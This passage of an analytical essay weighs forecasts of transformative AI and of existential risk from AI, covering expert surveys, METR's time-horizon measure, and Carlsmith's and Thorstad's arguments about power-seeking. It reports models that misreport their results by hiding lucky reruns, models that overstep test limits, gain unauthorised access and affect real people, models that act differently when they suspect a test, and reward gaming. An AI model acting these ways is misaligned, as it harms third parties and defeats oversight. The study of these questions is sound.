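50% + 25% × 6/15 = 60%.

That 60% assumes AGI arrives before 2100, so it has to be multiplied by the chance that it does:

0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, or 48%.

The most common mistake with these figures is probably leaving out the second step. Saying "Experts expect AGI by 2050" treats a conditional date as unconditional. On the panel's numbers, the overall chance is 40% by 2050 and doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. If the superforecasters' dates are spread out like the experts', their forecasts imply a chance of about 52% by 2056.

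The 48% is also only approximate, because it is the product of two medians, which may come from different forecasters. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2056, if it comes before 2100, at 60%, 20% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 60%, as in the real panel, and their product is 48%. But multiplying each forecaster's two figures gives chances of AGI by 2056 of 30%, 16% and about 86%, with a median of 30%. An exact figure for the real panel would require the same calculation, using each forecaster's own answers.

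### From AGI to transformative AI

The premise concerns transformative AI rather than AGI, and panellists might take years to agree that AGI had arrived. Another Wave 8 question is closer to the definition of transformative AI. It used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their impact on society. The scale puts electricity at Level 8 (a "technology of the century"), agriculture at Level 9, and the rise of humans at Level 10.

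On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at Level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at Level 10, for a combined 35% chance of an impact on the scale of agriculture or greater. The superforecasters' combined figure was 31.5%. In the panel's first wave, a year earlier, the experts' total was 32%. These levels don't correspond exactly to transformative AI, since the organisers have also given the printing press as an example of a Level 9 technology, and a change that size might fall short of the industrial revolution.

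This 35% by 2040 is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that the other answers imply (80% of 25%). Part of the gap may be statistical, because the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the 20% comes from medians. But the gap is also what one would expect if transformative AI is easier to reach than AGI. In that case 48% is too low for the premise. If the yearly chance implied by 35% over the 14 years to 2040 simply continued, the chance by 2056 would be

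1 − 0.65^(30/14) ≈ 60%.

Nobody on the panel gave that figure, and the yearly chance could rise or fall after 2040. Still, the figure suggests that switching from AGI to transformative AI could add ten percentage points or more.

The scale also shows how much the probability of transformative AI depends on the definition. Experts gave Level 8 alone a 35% chance too, so they put the chance of an impact at least as great as electricity's at 70%. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe electricity and the internet as "transformative" technologies. Someone who used the word in their sense could report a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2040, double the 35% relevant to this argument.

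### The disputed "rapid progress" question

An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer, independently develops cures for cancer, and does years of research in days or weeks. The organisers first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance, and two critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected.

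*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* pointed out that panellists had only three scenarios to choose from, so a vote for "rapid" might mean only that it was the closest match. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by a user called titotal, set out a more serious problem. The question had asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario when 2030 came, so the 23% was not a probability.

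An answer of 23% could come from an expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", or from one who saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. The institute corrected its report, but the old wording still circulates. The Wave 8 question on AGI also depends on a future vote, but it asks for the probability that the vote exceeds a set level, so its 80% is a probability.

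### Measured progress and its limits

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. METR measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For the best models, this horizon was around 110 minutes in early 2025 and had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

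Going from 110-minute tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, roughly a working year, takes ten doublings. If the trend of one doubling every seven months continued, models would get there in early 2031. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would bring the date forward to 2028.

Neither date is a forecast of transformative AI, because nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would be enough for it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made this point about their own earlier model, which used METR's measure to predict when AI would replace human programmers at leading AI companies. They thought that no finite horizon might correspond to that event. They also noted that people disagree sharply about whether the trend should bend upwards, which leads to vastly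 different predictions.

The measure is weakest for long tasks, where it now matters most. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set. When METR (2026) revised that set in January, it had recorded how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and had estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error could more than double or halve the horizons themselves.

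The same proportional increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So the speed of progress can change even while the doubling time stays steady.

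Test results may also overstate how well models do ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, and METR found that models do worse on messier ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular work of Epoch AI, a research institute, including graphic design and research planning. On average, the best two met 65% of the standard expected of staff.

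*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presented a new version of METR's measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, according to Newsroom America. One task that depended on judgement was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

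### The case for 2027

The shortest forecasts assume a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would almost certainly count as transformative.

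Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to push arrival past 2027 would lower a 50% forecast to 40%.

The AI Futures Project relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The AI Futures Project inferred from this estimate that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model had given that less than a 4% chance, so either the model or the new estimate was badly wrong.

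Outsiders can't easily tell which. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The AI Futures Project checked its conclusion with simple projections, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of them start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own reports about its staff and their work, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

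Other people also revised their views after METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Part of the post covers the many sceptics.

### What AI researchers that aren't human still can't do

A test from October 2026 shows how large the difference was between speeding up human researchers and replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training AI. Epoch compared their work with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model had to do the whole project, from finding an idea to analysing the results, with 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

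OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for how much its own method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found nothing that worked. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, then hid or played this down in their write-ups. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still fell short of it. This suggests that the models have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

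The test covers a single discovery, and Owen and Bye add that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse than current ones. The test is good evidence against the claim that companies could already do without human researchers. It is much weaker evidence about the end of 2027 and almost no evidence about 2056.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think AI's effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. For instance, a new drug has to go through years of clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it.

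They don't put a probability on transformative AI by 2056, and it isn't obvious that their argument lowers it much. Most of the effects can come after the forecast date, as in Muehlhauser's comparison with 1810. Slow institutions would reduce the probability if they could prevent a change on the scale of the industrial revolution or delay it by several decades. If they only spread the change over 20 years instead of five, the probability for 2056 stays about the same.

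### How earlier forecasts fared

Most of the overconfidence about human-level AI dates from 1956 to 1973, though the field still has a reputation for broken promises. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial software for narrow tasks. In the past two years forecasters have made predictions precise enough to score. Epoch AI helped analyse a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers LEAP's forecasts from late 2025. Cotra (2026) assessed her own forecasts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed theirs in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

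| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 88% | 81% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 14% | 33%, soon after the survey closed |
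| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Longest 50% time horizon by the end of 2026 (Cotra) | 24 hours | about 12 hours by early March |
| Pace of progress in 2025 relative to the *AI 2027* scenario (Lifland and Kokotajlo) | 100% | 65%, later revised to about 75% |

Most of the forecasts that missed were too low. LEAP's experts had expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro to reach 33%, or five of the test's 15 problems, only at the end of 2030, but a model reached that score within weeks. Domain experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was already higher than the long-run trend implied, and within two months she thought it was much too conservative, though the 12-hour measurement had a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours.

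The best-known forecast of very fast progress was wrong in the other direction. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI overtakes people during 2027, but by their own reckoning, the measures they tracked rose more slowly in 2025 than they had predicted. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later than many readers assumed. Those dates have since shifted considerably. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months.

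Accuracy in forecasting next year's benchmarks may be little help in judging who is right about 2056. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected AI to outdo workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People who agree about test scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. The strongest lesson is only that LEAP's experts tend to underestimate progress on benchmarks. They also gave their Wave 8 answers half a year before METR's report on Anthropic.

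Correcting for that tendency changes the 30-year probability only modestly. Moving all of the panel's AGI dates five years earlier raises it from 48% to 55%, and moving them five years later lowers it to 41%. The probability depends more on the chance that AGI comes at all this century. Someone who accepts the panel's dates but puts that chance at 40% rather than 80% gets a probability of 24% by 2056.

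## Estimating the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100

Forecasters have estimated the chance of existential catastrophe from AI in two main ways. Some divide the path to catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Others ask many people for their overall estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates ranging from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they have answered different questions.

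### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity. He focused on APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people.

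Each of his premises is about the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
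| 4. Some of the flawed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the 65% for the first premise from his own forecast of AI progress. He gave the second premise 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many tasks, though collections of narrow systems might perform the same tasks.

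He found the third premise much harder to judge. A developer only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually encounter, not in every conceivable one. Training might remove most of the tendency to seek power, and ordinary testing should expose many failures. But developers choose systems by their behavior, without fully understanding or controlling the systems' objectives. If being deployed would help a system achieve its objectives, it has a reason to behave well during tests, whatever those objectives are.

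If the first three premises hold, companies and governments will be tempted to use flawed systems. Carlsmith expected the less careful ones to use them, so he gave the fourth premise 65%. The damage it describes, $1 trillion, is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Going from there to disempowering humanity is a very large step, and people would have strong reasons to intervene, so he gave the fifth premise 40%. He admitted he hadn't thought much about the sixth.

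The resulting 5% already includes the chance that APS systems arrive by 2070. Dividing it by that chance, 65%, gives a risk of about 8% if they do arrive by then, roughly half of Beckstead's 15% for AGI.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Doubling the estimate does not take a great change of mind. Adding ten percentage points to each of the four middle premises gives

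0.65 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 10.4%,

and subtracting ten points from each gives 2.1%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises himself, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations were on his mind.

### How multiplying can mislead

Splitting an argument into many premises tends to produce a low estimate, because people hesitate to give any uncertain claim a probability near 100% and each extra premise lowers the product. Suppose someone divides Carlsmith's fourth premise into three steps. To keep the premise at 65%, they would have to give each step about 87%. If that feels overconfident and they choose 80% instead, the premise falls to 51% and the final estimate to 4%, even though they have learned nothing new about AI.

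People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The fifth premise applies only if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, which means that regulators and developers have failed to stop them at least once. Someone who forgets this and estimates how likely today's world is to lose control to machines might say 10%. Using 10% instead of 40% cuts the overall probability to 1.3%.

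To check for this bias, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he had spent months with the six-premise version and tried to keep the numbers consistent. He also points out that using fewer premises can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

A chain of premises can also understate the risk, because it counts only catastrophes in which every premise holds. Systems without strategic awareness might still seek power, and someone might build APS systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out people using AI to seize power for themselves, and disasters in which AI systems go wrong without seeking power. If his six probabilities are right, their product is therefore a lower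 bound on the risk from AI.

The chain also covers only the period up to 2070. If the chance of APS systems by 2100 were 80%, and the other five probabilities stayed the same, the product would be 6.3%.

### Ord's one in six

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates of existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six from any cause and one in ten from AI that does not share human values.

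These figures are Ord's own judgements after years of studying the subject, not the output of a model, and he meant them to convey the right order of magnitude. He has explained the figure for AI as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. The 50% was in line with surveys of AI researchers at the time. The 20% is a judgement about how hard it will be to control such systems and how well people will respond, so anyone who disagrees with Ord about the risk should probably question that number first.

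Other writers often misstate Ord's estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, reports his one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100. But Ord's estimate runs to 2120 and covers every way of destroying humanity's long-term potential, including some that leave billions of people alive.

### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues. It was the largest survey of its kind, and people usually summarise it as finding that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction.

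The researchers were not asked about extinction alone, and they did not all answer the same question. Each saw one of three versions:

- What is the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.
- What is the probability that people's inability to control future advanced AI causes this? The median of 661 answers was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.
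- What is the probability that future AI advances cause this within the next 100 years? The median of 655 answers was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

These results are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the group asked only about loss of control gave a median twice as high. The wording of that question may have raised the estimates, because the phrase "inability to control" brings a vivid scenario to mind.

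Grace and colleagues cite a much more extreme case: college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. Specialists with mathematical training may be less easily swayed, but the difference between 5% and 10% in this survey still means little.

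Only 15% of the researchers invited took part. Those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures, perhaps because studying the subject makes people more worried or because worried people are more likely to study it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, so they may be skilled at building AI systems without having considered the arguments on either side.

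### What forecasters expect

From June to October 2022, 169 forecasters took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made their own estimates, worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their figures. The group consisted of superforecasters and experts, including about 30 experts in AI. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports a median of 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

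The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. The fifth of the superforecasters who did this best had a median estimate of 0.088%, and the top fifth of the AI experts, just five people, had a median of 0.24%. These low medians are weak evidence that better forecasters see less danger, because superforecasters owed their higher scores to predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

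The team discussions help explain the low figures. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be logistically very hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or technology that doesn't exist yet, and might need to succeed only once. The sceptics made a good argument against extinction, but it has little bearing on disempowerment, because AI systems could take control of the world's governments and economy without finding every remote village.

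Doubts about whether AGI would arrive explain some, but not all, of the superforecasters' scepticism. In a follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters whose median estimate for extinction from AI had been 0.225% gave a median of 1% when asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The median among the AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. These increases may be slightly overstated because the follow-up asked about extinction from any cause. The expert panel's 2026 forecasts imply at least a 60% chance that AGI arrives by 2070, although under a different definition of AGI. Combining that with the superforecasters' 1% gives a risk of about 0.6%. Their earlier figure therefore looks too low by their own reasoning, but shorter timelines alone would not bring them close to the AI experts' estimates.

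More recent forecasts come from the same institute's expert panel, LEAP. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked about a global catastrophe caused by AI (more than 10% of people dead within five years). Forecasters gave separate answers for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The median expert's answers were:

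| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row gives the risk under one scenario, so an overall forecast also requires the probability of each scenario, including a moderate one between these two. Moving ten percentage points of probability from "slow" to "rapid" adds 0.8 points to the risk by 2100. The panel's earlier 23% for the rapid scenario can't be used as a weight because it was not a probability.

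*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026, users of Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, gave a mean estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about three percentage points of that.

### What AI safety leaders expect

The highest figures from any group of specialists come from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

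The question did not mention AI, so the estimates also cover nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that might end human control. Most respondents were probably thinking mainly of AI, but one attributed most of their estimate to events such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

A more serious problem is that people attend such a meeting partly because of their answer to this question. Someone who studies AI risk and concludes that it is about 0.1% will probably work on something else. The organisers also chose whom to invite and circulated memos on the risks, which some guests read before they answered. This doesn't show that 25% is too high, since these people know the arguments well, but their agreement that the risk is large adds little to the arguments that persuaded them.

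Carlsmith's chain also excludes the danger of people using AI to seize power. That omission seems important, since 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the field to put more effort into preventing such power grabs.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the question

The table sorts the estimates by outcome. Figures for groups other than Metaculus are medians, and the risk is from AI unless otherwise noted.

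| Outcome | Who, and when | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | By 2100 | 3% |
| | Metaculus users, March 2026 (includes near-extinction) | By 2100 | about 3% (from a mean) |
| **Extinction or permanent disempowerment** | AI researchers, 2023 | No limit | 5% |
| | AI researchers, 2023 (through loss of control) | No limit | 10% |
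| | AI researchers, 2023 | Within 100 years | 5% |
| | AI safety leaders, February 2026 (any cause) | By 2100 | 25% |
| **Existential catastrophe** | Ord, 2020 | By 2120 | 10% |
| | Carlsmith, 2021 (power-seeking AI only) | By 2070 | about 5%, then over 10% in 2022 |
| **Global catastrophe** | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | By 2100 | 12% |
| | LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | By 2100 | 2% |
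| | LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | By 2100 | 10% |

The tournament asked the same groups to forecast both extinction and global catastrophe, and their estimates differed nearly as much between the two outcomes as between the groups. Superforecasters thought a global catastrophe was 5.6 times as likely as extinction, and AI experts thought it was four times as likely. The experts' estimate was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for global catastrophe and eight times theirs for extinction.

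Applying the same ratios to LEAP's forecasts gives estimates of extinction risk. If between a sixth and a quarter of the risk of global catastrophe is a risk of extinction, the panel's 10% chance of catastrophe in the rapid scenario implies about a 2% chance of extinction, and its 2% in the slow scenario implies less than 0.5%. These estimates are rough because the ratios come from answers other people gave four years earlier.

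Disempowerment complicates the comparison further because it need not involve many deaths. A forecaster might give a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, split evenly between extinction and a disaster from which civilisation recovers, and a further 8% chance that AI takes lasting control while killing few people. The same beliefs would lead that forecaster to report 1% in the tournament's extinction question, 2% in LEAP and 9% in the survey of AI researchers.

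Forecasters also disagree about what "disempowerment" includes. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if AI systems are in charge but human values still have a major influence.

But wording can't explain all the differences, because the safety leaders and the AI researchers answered similar questions and their medians were 25% and 5%. Selection can produce even larger differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% among people surveyed before an event on the subject at Harvard University. Their question was adapted from the one that had produced the researchers' 5%. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead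 of asking for a number, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the same question. Their answers are not independent evidence, because the models were trained on text that includes many of the estimates above.

### The case against power-seeking

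Carlsmith's third and fourth premises draw on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means. Money, self-preservation and power are useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI system might seek them whatever its goal is. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that nobody has established instrumental convergence in a form strong enough to support a forecast of catastrophe.

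Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but argues that agents with those goals won't necessarily seek it, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. And it certainly doesn't follow from power's usefulness that agents would seek so much of it that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity. The argument depends on this last claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit".

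Defenders of the claim can point out how often training gives AI systems the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one system for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that a system can be slightly misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it cares a little too much about people drinking green tea.

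He also thinks that language models understand morality well enough to avoid the worst mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

Another defence is a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or stay on and choose between two other states. If three different rewards are assigned at random, shutdown gets the highest a third of the time, so staying on is better two thirds of the time. With ten other states to choose from, staying on is better in ten cases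 out of eleven. This seems to show that most agents would resist being switched off.

Thorstad responds by replacing the single shutdown state with a network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the outside world has ten, the best state is in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 110. Either adding Dreamland gives developers an easy way to make AI harmless, or a sensible agent would treat its 100 states as more or less the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do.

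His deeper objection is that the theorem is about randomly shuffled rewards, while developers train AI systems towards particular goals. Suppose a decent person could help an old lady cross the road, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Three quarters of the random rearrangements of that person's values would rank one of the crimes first, but that doesn't mean the person is decent by luck.

AI researchers were also more doubtful about power-seeking than about other worrying behaviour. Grace and colleagues asked which of eleven traits at least some leading AI systems would have in 2043. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to attain power, less than an even chance.

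### How far the objection goes

The best reply, from Carlsmith's report, is that no single AI system has to want to disempower humanity. His fifth premise is that power-seeking could disempower humanity "in aggregate". Many systems might each take a little more money, computing power or influence than anyone intended, while competing and cooperating with one another. As Carlsmith points out, no individual human rules the world, but chimpanzees are still at humanity's mercy. Many AI systems with moderately bad goals might leave people in a similar position.

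Thorstad's objection still has some force against this version. Systems that cared enough about people would presumably notice that humans were losing control and hold back or help them regain it. The argument then depends on whether AI systems act on the moral reasons they can state.

A test in summer 2026 is direct evidence on that point. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute later replayed the scenario. Its October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack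 less likely. Yet when the institute asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

A sensible answer about curing cancer is therefore less reassuring than Thorstad suggests. The test does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either. The model was carrying out a hacking task with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and it showed no sign of seeking control beyond what the task seemed to require. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they did not suspect a test.

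Thorstad does not offer a probability of his own. To show that an argument is unproven is not to show that its conclusion is very unlikely, and Carlsmith had given his third premise only 40%. Suppose a reader finds Thorstad persuasive and cuts the third premise to 10% and the fourth to 30%. The chain then gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.6%.

That is almost nine times lower than Carlsmith's original estimate and below Nanda's threshold of 1%, but it excludes other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power.

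### What current systems reveal about the risk

AI companies now publish assessments of the danger from their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. But the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

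METR staff reviewed that part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

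The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

For a forecast to 2100, their reasoning matters more than their verdict on the July models. If the risk is low because models can't yet do enough harm, that reason will stop applying as they improve. Several years without a catastrophe would therefore not be strong evidence that Carlsmith's third premise is false, because the systems he was worried about may not have existed yet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much more private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's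 early warning threshold for automating research. This suggests that models' limited capabilities may already be providing less protection.

LEAP's Wave 9 closed on 10 June, so its experts gave their forecasts before Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and before the UK AI Security Institute published its report on Mythos 5 on 4 August. Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on 30 July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four. In each case, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error had connected it to the real internet.

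It isn't clear how far these incidents should move the panel's 2% and 10%, because the experts already expected much worse. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and none of the incidents came close to that. Carlsmith also expected "warning shots", in which people catch fairly weak systems misbehaving. He thought such failures should make people more worried about whether developers can control stronger systems, which would raise the probability of his third premise. But they also give developers and governments time to respond, which could lower the probabilities of the fourth and fifth. Whether the incidents raise or lower the risk by 2100 depends partly on that response.

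## Reaching one probability from estimates that disagree

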